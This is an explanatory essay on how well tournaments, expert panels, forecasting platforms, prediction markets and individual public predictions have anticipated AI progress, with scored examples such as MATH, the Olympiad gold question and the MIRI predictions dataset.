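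Participants worked through four stages, forecasting and then trying to persuade one another. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. All forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

Discussion improved forecasts on some questions. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had already achieved. They raised their forecasts substantially by the final stage, and one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Discussion seems to have made forecasts of AI training costs worse. The experts' initial forecasts for 2030 were much higher than the superforecasters', but the experts lowered theirs a lot while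 the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. The groups' final forecasts for the most expensive training run were between roughly $100 million and $180 million. One argument for low figures was that costs had stayed around $10 million for several years. Planned Obsolescence called the result a massive underestimate, and in 2023 expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025.

#### Scoring the first 38 questions

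By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to each of four AI outcomes. In this table, QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts, and the bits of surprise are calculated from the probabilities.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Surprise | Domain experts | Surprise |
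|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |

The Olympiad surprised both groups most. The superforecasters had given the gold medal a probability of 2.3%, or about one in 43. That makes it a little more surprising than five coin tosses in a row landing heads, at 5.4 bits. The experts had given it 8.6%, about one in 12 or 3.5 bits, which is close to the 8% Christiano gave in his forecast with Yudkowsky. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI should have favoured the experts by nearly four to one after this result, because they had given it nearly four times the probability.

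Over all four outcomes, the surprise adds up to 15 bits for the superforecasters and 9 for the experts. These totals exaggerate the difference because the same advances in language models led to all four, but the experts did better on each outcome. Steinhardt also ranked the tournament's AI experts above its superforecasters in 2023, before the 2024 questions resolved, using newer Metaculus forecasts in place of the results.

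The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but they gave the four outcomes an average probability of only about 25%. A reader who relied on their forecasts would still have been surprised by AI in 2025.

#### Why the groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

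The superforecasters must have made up for their weaker AI forecasts on other subjects, and they did so on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Both groups were too optimistic in each case, but the superforecasters were less so. The same caution about new technology would explain their results in both fields, since AI progressed quickly and climate technology slowly.

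The tie is therefore weak evidence about which group to consult on AI, because the overall score depends on the mix of subjects. A tournament with more questions about benchmarks and fewer about hydrogen would probably have put the experts ahead. The broad comparison with the public is much clearer, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

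#### Why simple rules did so well

Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

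The institute attributes this result to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. When events are rare, a rule that always says 0% can outscore a good forecaster over a short period. If each of ten unrelated events has a 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 5% every time has the probabilities exactly right, but there is a 60% chance that none of the events occurs. In that case, the 0% rule gets the better score. Over many more questions, some of the events would happen, and the rule would score worse for having given them no chance.

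Extrapolation's success over the whole tournament is poor evidence that it would have predicted the AI results, because AI benchmark records can jump suddenly. The published record on MATH had stayed at about 7% for well over a year until the day before the first deadline in Steinhardt's contest. Either extrapolation rule would have predicted about 7% and missed by more than the human forecasters did. A straight line through the 2021 and June 2022 records, however, would have passed 100% by about the middle of 2023.

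#### Accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The institute had hoped that short-run questions would help settle disagreements about the long run. If people who worry about extinction were better forecasters than people who don't, that would be a reason to take their worry more seriously. The institute divided participants into quartiles by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

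Several reasons are plausible. The forecasters were so close in accuracy that 38 questions produce a noisy ranking, and noise weakens any correlation. People who expected fast change in every technology did better on the AI questions but worse on the hydrogen ones. The questions also barely covered what the two sides disagree about. A person who fears AI and a person who doesn't can give the same forecast for a MATH score in 2024 but disagree completely about whether people could control a system much more capable than themselves.

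The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The organisers relied on his opinion because they had no better criterion for such a vague milestone. Superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### A standing panel

The XPT collected forecasts over a few months of 2022, and the participants had probably changed their minds by the time those forecasts could be scored. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, sends the same people new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

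"Expert" has a broader meaning here than in the surveys of conference authors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered the second survey: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between the professions, although a panel like this might be expected to know less about AI than one drawn from machine-learning conferences.

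The panel requires more effort than an ordinary survey. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons. For numerical questions, they give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. These let Murphy and colleagues separate disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty, and each accounted for about half of the total spread. The top quarter of experts predicted that drugs discovered with AI would bring in more than half of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter predicted less than a tenth.

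The Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to an early question put to its LEAP panel, despite the careful format. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description when the time came. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" and the rest something else thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote. After readers pointed this out, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had launched the panel.

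### Forecasts that the models soon passed

The fourth LEAP survey, held between 20 November and 20 December 2025, asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores might be lower, but the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more regardless.

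A reader's comment under the report makes the miss look smaller. The set had only 15 hard problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to two problems solved by a single model, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The error is real, but a difference of three programming problems is weak evidence of how far AI had outrun expectations. The format also favours high results, because the best score on any of the changing sets decides the question.

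In a separate 2025 study, the same institute asked biologists and biosecurity specialists when AI would match a team of top virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory work. Most expected this after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test existing models, and found that OpenAI's o3 had probably reached that level. These experts had mainly misjudged what AI could already do, much like the researchers in the 2022 survey who expected AI to take several more years to reach milestones it had already passed. The test score may still overstate how useful the model's advice would be in actual laboratory work.

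### Asking the panel again

Nine months after the first survey, LEAP again asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took both surveys.

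| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The earlier attempt to re-question survey respondents, in 2019, had only 49 people to compare. LEAP had 264 experts and superforecasters, enough to see how individuals' answers changed. Almost three quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. Although the average rose, many people became less impressed by AI during the same nine months.

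The superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, and on some questions they had come to expect faster progress than the experts. LEAP asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, using the METR test that figured in arguments about the 2025 Olympiad. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. In the XPT and LEAP's earlier surveys, the experts had usually expected faster progress than the superforecasters.

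A shorter-range question on the same test could be checked almost immediately. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that any model could complete with 80% success took a person about an hour and a half. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel had expected slightly more than one doubling in over eight months, and one doubling took eighteen days. As with Minerva, a single model accounted for the whole jump, so progress in those weeks is weak evidence of the pace for the year. But the public's forecast was already too low, and another half-hour or so of progress by December would make the other two groups' forecasts too low as well.

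LEAP also asked its panel, in its fifth survey, published in February 2026, when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more bullish about this than the full report did. Good Judgment runs the superforecaster pool, so it has an interest in the answer. In July the institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning that it could no longer tell their accuracy apart statistically. Parity falls short of beating superforecasters, so the announcement doesn't resolve the survey's question. But it changed the mind of Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company and had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete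 with the best human forecasters. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting contest.

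## Open contests, forecasting platforms and markets

Anyone can answer a question on a forecasting platform and revise their answer until the question closes, whereas the organisers of a panel decide who answers and when. The platform stores the combined estimate for each day, so people can later look up what the crowd expected just before a milestone.

A post quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* tracks the median forecast for when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. Fourteen years of that seventeen-year shift came in the first twelve months, which included Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark. A survey repeated every few years could not have dated the change so closely. The post doesn't name its platform, but its last figure agrees with Metaculus' *When will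 an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, where the median was July 2026 by October 2024.

### How the curve can mislead

The people behind these estimates are self-selected rather than sampled. They answer a question because it interests them, and market traders who think the price is about right have no reason to trade.

Some prediction markets have very few traders. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* stood at 12% just before the contest, with nine traders. Real-money markets can be small too. Polymarket, where people bet in dollars, opened a market on Olympiad gold in 2026. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, a record of that market's trades, lists 99 traders, about $6,000 in total bets and $1,596 available to trade against. Recent purchases ranged from 66 cents to about $10, at prices that implied an 82% chance. One person with a few hundred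 dollars could probably have changed that figure substantially.

Old answers are the larger problem on platforms without money. Suppose 100 people forecast 2040 for some milestone, and a breakthrough then persuades all of them that 2030 is more likely. If only 40 update their answers, the unweighted median is still 2040. It stays there until half have updated, then jumps toward 2030. Giving recent answers more weight shortens the delay but also makes the estimate depend more on the people who visit most often.

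A crowd's estimates can also contradict each other. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) concerns a prize that the trading firm XTX Markets offers for an AI that performs at gold-medal standard. Shortly before the 2025 Olympiad, the crowd gave a 17% chance to 2025, 32% to 2026, 23.8% to 2027 and 35.8% to 2028 or later. Only one of these outcomes can happen, so the probabilities should not total more than 100%, but they total 108.6%.

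Market prices are less likely to go out of date, because traders can profit by correcting them. Their weakness is that a bet ties up money until the question resolves. If savings earn 4% a year, a dollar due in three years is worth 89 cents today. A trader who is certain that an event won't happen therefore has no reason to pay more than 89 cents for "No", and "Yes" can stay at 11 cents even if nobody expects the event. Manifold has eased the problem by lending traders play money against their open bets. When it resumed the loans after a break, one trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* announced this and offered to buy 10,000 units' worth of "Yes" at 70%.

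### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned AI forecasts from Metaculus, with prize money for the forecasters. The 111 questions had horizons of six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, using the combined forecast at each question's close.

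To test for bias, Prieto found the percentile of the crowd's probability distribution at which each true value fell. If a crowd is unbiased, about a tenth of the true values should fall in each tenth of the distribution. Across all questions, he found no significant departure from that pattern. But the crowd underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It may also have slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies. These opposite errors cancelled out when the questions were combined, much as the errors about language and games had in the 2016 survey of researchers.

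The pattern is consistent with AI improving quickly on well-defined tests while its practical effects lag behind. Prieto was wary of that reading because some of the other measures have little to do with AI. Several computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The number of papers published in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

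The crowd was only modestly accurate. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which spreading belief evenly over the permitted range earns zero and higher is better. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus, and about 30% scored below zero. The questions may have been unusually hard, or forecasters may have worked on them less carefully. An earlier Metaculus contest on AI, with a mixture of top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77, but on only eleven questions of this type.

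Forecasts made about two years ahead scored no worse than those made less than a year ahead. The number of forecasters made no difference either, but every question had between 25 and 100 of them, and adding people to a crowd of that size may improve accuracy very little.

Prieto saw no common cause behind the largest errors. None seemed to him to result from a paper published just before the deadline, as Minerva's was. When the crowd was too optimistic, the true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With well-calibrated forecasts, four times as many results would fall in the second range as in the first. The crowd was therefore overconfident when it expected fast progress, even though it usually underestimated progress on benchmarks.

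### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, an online publication about AI, invited its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts' score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
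| SWE-bench Verified: fixing problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

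The benchmark forecasts were mostly close, though a little less so than Epoch AI first thought. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a best known score of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath appears to be the most accurate in the table, within a point of the result, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* show that about a third of entrants answered before the announcement. A different mix of early and late answers would have made the overall median less accurate.

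On Cybench, some respondents judged the tasks hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others thought that laboratories would avoid reporting high scores because skill at hacking might bring unwelcome scrutiny. Their forecasts therefore covered what companies would publish as well as what their models could do.

The largest error was in forecasting revenue. Some respondents may have confused *annualised* revenue, the current rate of income scaled up to a full year, with the total for 2025. But of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly used the annualised figure and only two clearly used the total. The starting value was also out of date because it included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the correct value at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion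 even from the correct starting value, but it grew almost fivefold.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of four risks from its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Many doubted that a model could give a beginner meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened. The Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, before the end of the year.

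Some people also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. On six of the seven questions in the table, between 70% and 87% of the ranges did, but on revenue only 58% did. The overall average of 77% is close to 80%, but it is weak evidence of good calibration because it rests on only seven outcomes, each shared by everyone who answered that question. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine-learning security who collected forecasts about AI from readers of his website, found them overconfident.

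#### Whose beliefs the survey measured

The AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Of these, 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, whereas the conference authors whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Three quarters of the AI Digest's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

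Their accuracy on benchmarks therefore shows that well-informed enthusiasts could foresee a year of progress, but not whether most researchers did. Their underestimates are more informative about the field. This group expected unusually fast progress and still put revenue at half its eventual level, so people with more conservative views, whom nobody asked, probably expected even lower revenue.

Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not significant. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped run the survey, notes that the benchmark results would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think they reveal little about when machines will do every job, so one year of scores isn't enough to tell which group is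 right about HLMI.

The 2026 edition closed to entries on 25 January 2026. It again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Its forecasts run to the end of the year, so nobody can grade them in full yet.

### Olympiad gold as a test of wording

Before OpenAI and Google reported gold medals in July 2025, several platforms had questions with almost the same title. Their rules differed enough that one event could satisfy some questions and leave others open.

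The largest Manifold market, which grew out of the forecasts by Christiano and Yudkowsky, had about 2,900 traders and stood at 45% shortly before the announcements. It would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders had to predict their judgement as well as the AI's result. When the market was at about 81%, two traders were still arguing over whether a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems would count if the model had never seen them. Christiano replied that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

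In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano set out what he would count as gold. The AI would have four and a half hours for each day's problems, like the human contestants, and would get no credit for partial solutions. A company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems, or enter a hundred systems and report the best one. He had given this version an 8% chance. He thought he would have said 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of that year, and much more if they could attempt any past Olympiad at any time.

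Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* had fuller written rules. It covered only the 2025 problems, banned internet access and required a report within a month of the contest. Its price was 65% with 36 traders by September 2024 and 77% with 52 by January 2025, but had fallen to 44% with 294 by the start of July. One likely reason for the fall is that leading models scored under 5% on the proofs in the American olympiad in a spring test, which traders discussed at length. A newer Google model soon reached about 25% on the same test.

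Polymarket's market accepted evidence from only two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the prize backed by XTX Markets. Kalshi, another real-money exchange, relied on almost the same pair for its market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year*. The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, but neither market listed his organisation as a source. In the last Polymarket trades that Struct records, "No" sold for 99.9 cents on the dollar. Both companies had already reported gold by then, so anyone buying at that price was betting on how the rules would apply.

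Metaculus asked forecasters for a date instead of a probability, and its question required the AI to be open-source. Neither medal-winning system was open-source, so Metaculus kept the question open.

| Question | What had to happen | Before the contest | After the gold medals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, largest market | An AI built before the contest wins gold, and Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges it | 45% | Condition met when Christiano conceded |
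| Manifold, 2025 contest only | Gold-level score within the human time limits, reported within a month | 44% | Conditions met |
| Polymarket | One of two named competitions shows that an AI has won | About 30% on real-money markets, by one Manifold trader's account | Last trades at 0.1% |
| Metaculus, open-source AI | An open-source AI wins gold | Median 21 June 2026 | Still open, median 15 August 2026 |
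| Metaculus, public language model | A publicly available language model achieves gold | Median 10 January 2026 | Still open, median 7 July 2026 |

Both Metaculus medians moved later after AI had won gold, probably because no winner at the 2025 contest had met the questions' criteria and the next Olympiad was a year away. The shift is therefore weak evidence that forecasters had become more pessimistic about what AI can do. Few people supplied these estimates. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024) had 21 forecasters at one point before the contest and 28 after it.

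#### How the Manifold markets ended

Manifold's rulings are consistent once one accounts for differences between the questions. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, the entry for mathematics resolved "Yes", as did the 2025 entry on *What years will AI win IMO bronze (or higher)*. A duplicate of the largest market had no traders and was already labelled "resolved N/A" in April 2025, three months before the contest, so the label was not a judgement on the medals.

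Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved "No" on 29 July. Its creator wanted to know whether people outside the laboratories could have produced winning solutions with a model they already had. One trader objected that researchers had since obtained gold-level answers from a public Google model by prompting it carefully. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints, and that anyone who knows the solutions can steer a model towards them, even unintentionally. He offered to pay "Yes" bettors twice their lost winnings if the same prompts and models also reached gold or close to it on the 2026 problems.

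A price can also combine different expectations about how an event will happen. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes a forecast from before the contest that gave AlphaProof, Google's specialised system for formal proofs, a 70% chance of gold. The forecaster could have bought "Yes" at 45% and been paid even though general language models won gold instead.

The two Manifold markets with general rules most closely match the broad question of whether any AI would reach gold in 2025, and their probabilities were within a percentage point of each other. At 45%, the result carried 1.2 bits of surprise. Mowshowitz was right that prediction markets rated gold unlikely, but these two put it only slightly below even odds. The real-money price of about 30% would make the surprise 1.7 bits, but its traders may have had more doubts about the paperwork than about the AI's ability.

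## Public predictions by named people

Surveys, contests and markets miss much of the history of AI. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, knew of no survey about human-level machines between the 1972 poll and 2005. For those decades, the main record is what individuals said in books, talks and interviews. These statements usually come with a name and a date, and well-known people may lose some reputation if they are badly wrong. But nobody asked all these people the same question, and most researchers never made a public prediction.

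### How a remark becomes a date

The Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned a collection of such statements. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 indicated when AI would match human abilities in general, rather than reach a narrower milestone such as winning at Go.

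The statements took many forms, and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reduced each to a single year using rules he explains in *AI timeline prediction data*. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the stated year if someone gave it a 50% chance. Some people had predicted only a weaker system or a superintelligent one. He used their dates unchanged because the list contained about as many predictions of weaker systems as of superintelligent ones.

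A phrase like "within thirty years" was harder to date, because it can describe a range or an end date. If someone said it in 2000, the prediction could be dated to 2015, the midpoint of the range, or to 2030. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and decided case by case. AI Impacts points out in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that his method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the two speakers probably mean much the same thing. Armstrong also published the data without his dates and invited readers to date the predictions using their own rules. The list includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by in 2012.

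### The claim that experts were no better

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 predicted dates in *How We’re Predicting AI*. Expert predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, made in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Some of that peak could come from the coding, since treating "within forty years" as a range gives a midpoint of twenty years. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not visibly improve predictions of when AI would arrive.

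Research on expert judgement had led Armstrong and Sotala to expect these predictions to be unreliable. Experts tend to do well on repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, and a person who predicts human-level AI decades ahead gets no such feedback. The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the speaker's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the speaker's expected death.

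Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether each person was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, where 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority" and 33 were not. Armstrong and Sotala had given the same numbers for experts and non-experts. Sotala suggested that this label had been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and both authors accepted the correction.

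The label "expert" seems to have meant that a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. An AI researcher who gave an argument would count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers would count as an expert. Five people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups because they had given reasons for one prediction but not another. Grace thought only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group, but she had not checked them all and did not think people could learn much about experts from the result.

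Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouped by the speaker's field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) researchers work directly on building machines with general, human-like abilities.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

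The groups now look quite different, although some contain very few people. The dates are still widely spread after the correction, because that spread doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. The finding about lifespans also still holds. Armstrong thought that every group except "everyone else" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but that preference is weak among AI researchers outside AGI. The claim that experts and non-experts predict alike no longer holds. The table doesn't show that experts predict better either, since groups can disagree without any of them being right.

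#### Why failed predictions look short

Armstrong and Sotala had also argued that because failed predictions resembled the whole collection, recent ones probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, without AI, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three of the ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions, because shorter predictions reach their dates sooner.

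If people had kept predicting in the same way, the failed predictions should have had shorter timelines than the collection as a whole. A close match between the two suggests that habits had changed, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred. But AI Impacts also directly compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found them much alike, so the fifteen failed predictions are weak evidence either way.

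### Why public predictions come early

Before analysing the collection, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results entered as one person's view, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years. It also added a few predictions that the search had missed, which brought the total to 65. It replaced Armstrong's single year with two: the latest year by which a statement implied that AI was still unlikely, and the earliest by which it implied that AI was likely. A statement that says only "not by 2080" gives just the first date. The medians were 2033 and 2037.

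For seven surveys, AI Impacts then compared the median with public statements by similar kinds of people. Three of the medians fell within the range of the statements. In one set of interviews, the median for AI researchers was 11 years later than the statements, while the median for AGI researchers was two years earlier. The median was seven years later in a survey at an AGI conference and 23 years later in a survey of people mostly outside both fields. AI Impacts puts the typical gap at about a decade, but the evidence is limited because the interviews appear on both sides of the comparison and the 23-year gap depends on six public statements. The true gap may also be larger, since a person who says that AI will exist by 2060 may think it likely long before then, so the recorded date can be too late.

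Selection bias could produce such a gap even if everyone is honest. Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within twenty years and 80 expect it later. Half of the first group publish a prediction, because they have something exciting to say, but only one in twenty of the second group does. The public record then contains ten early predictions and four late ones, so 71% of the published predictions are early, although only 20% of the researchers expect human-level AI that soon. A more thorough search would not correct this, because the missing opinions were never published.

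The way the predictions were gathered also affected which ones were included. Muehlhauser, who had helped to commission the collection while at the Singularity Institute, found that three groups supplied 46 of the 65 predictions. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a site that MIRI had created, and one of the futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had co-founded MIRI. People from the machine-learning community might have found a different set of predictions. Muehlhauser came across several that the collection lacked.

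A predictor's age had almost no correlation (−0.017) with how long they expected AI to take, which is further evidence against the theory that people predict AI within their own lifetimes.

All six predictions made before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the median of 30 years. This would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time if each were an independent draw, but they were hardly independent. When the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people within his lifetime, he added that he believed his fellow pioneer Herbert Simon and Simon's colleagues agreed.

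The 1972 poll's median of fifty years suggests that these six were not typical of the field. But the poll came near the end of the optimistic period, and researchers might have given earlier dates in 1962.

### Did the field always over-promise?

Muehlhauser tested the common belief that AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much, which many people take as a reason to discount current forecasts. He read histories of the field and traced famous predictions to their original sources. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, when some researchers did make overly optimistic predictions. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be able to improve themselves and take over the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he had revised his estimate for a machine cleverer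 than any person to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Other famous examples are less reliable than they look. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and described the robot as fit to roam the moon, although it could barely get down a straight corridor. The MIRI collection still has an entry for Darrach under "expert authority".

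Minsky later recalled that he had agreed with his fellow pioneer John McCarthy, who said that AI might take from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky citing that range is from 1981, so it doesn't show what he thought in 1970.

Simon's best-known prediction, made in 1960, was that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser notes that Simon went on to list jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage, such as work on rough ground or face to face with customers. This list changes the prediction less than Muehlhauser suggests, because people can have a comparative advantage at a job that machines can also do. Simon was still predicting very capable machines by 1980, though not that they would do every job more cheaply than people.

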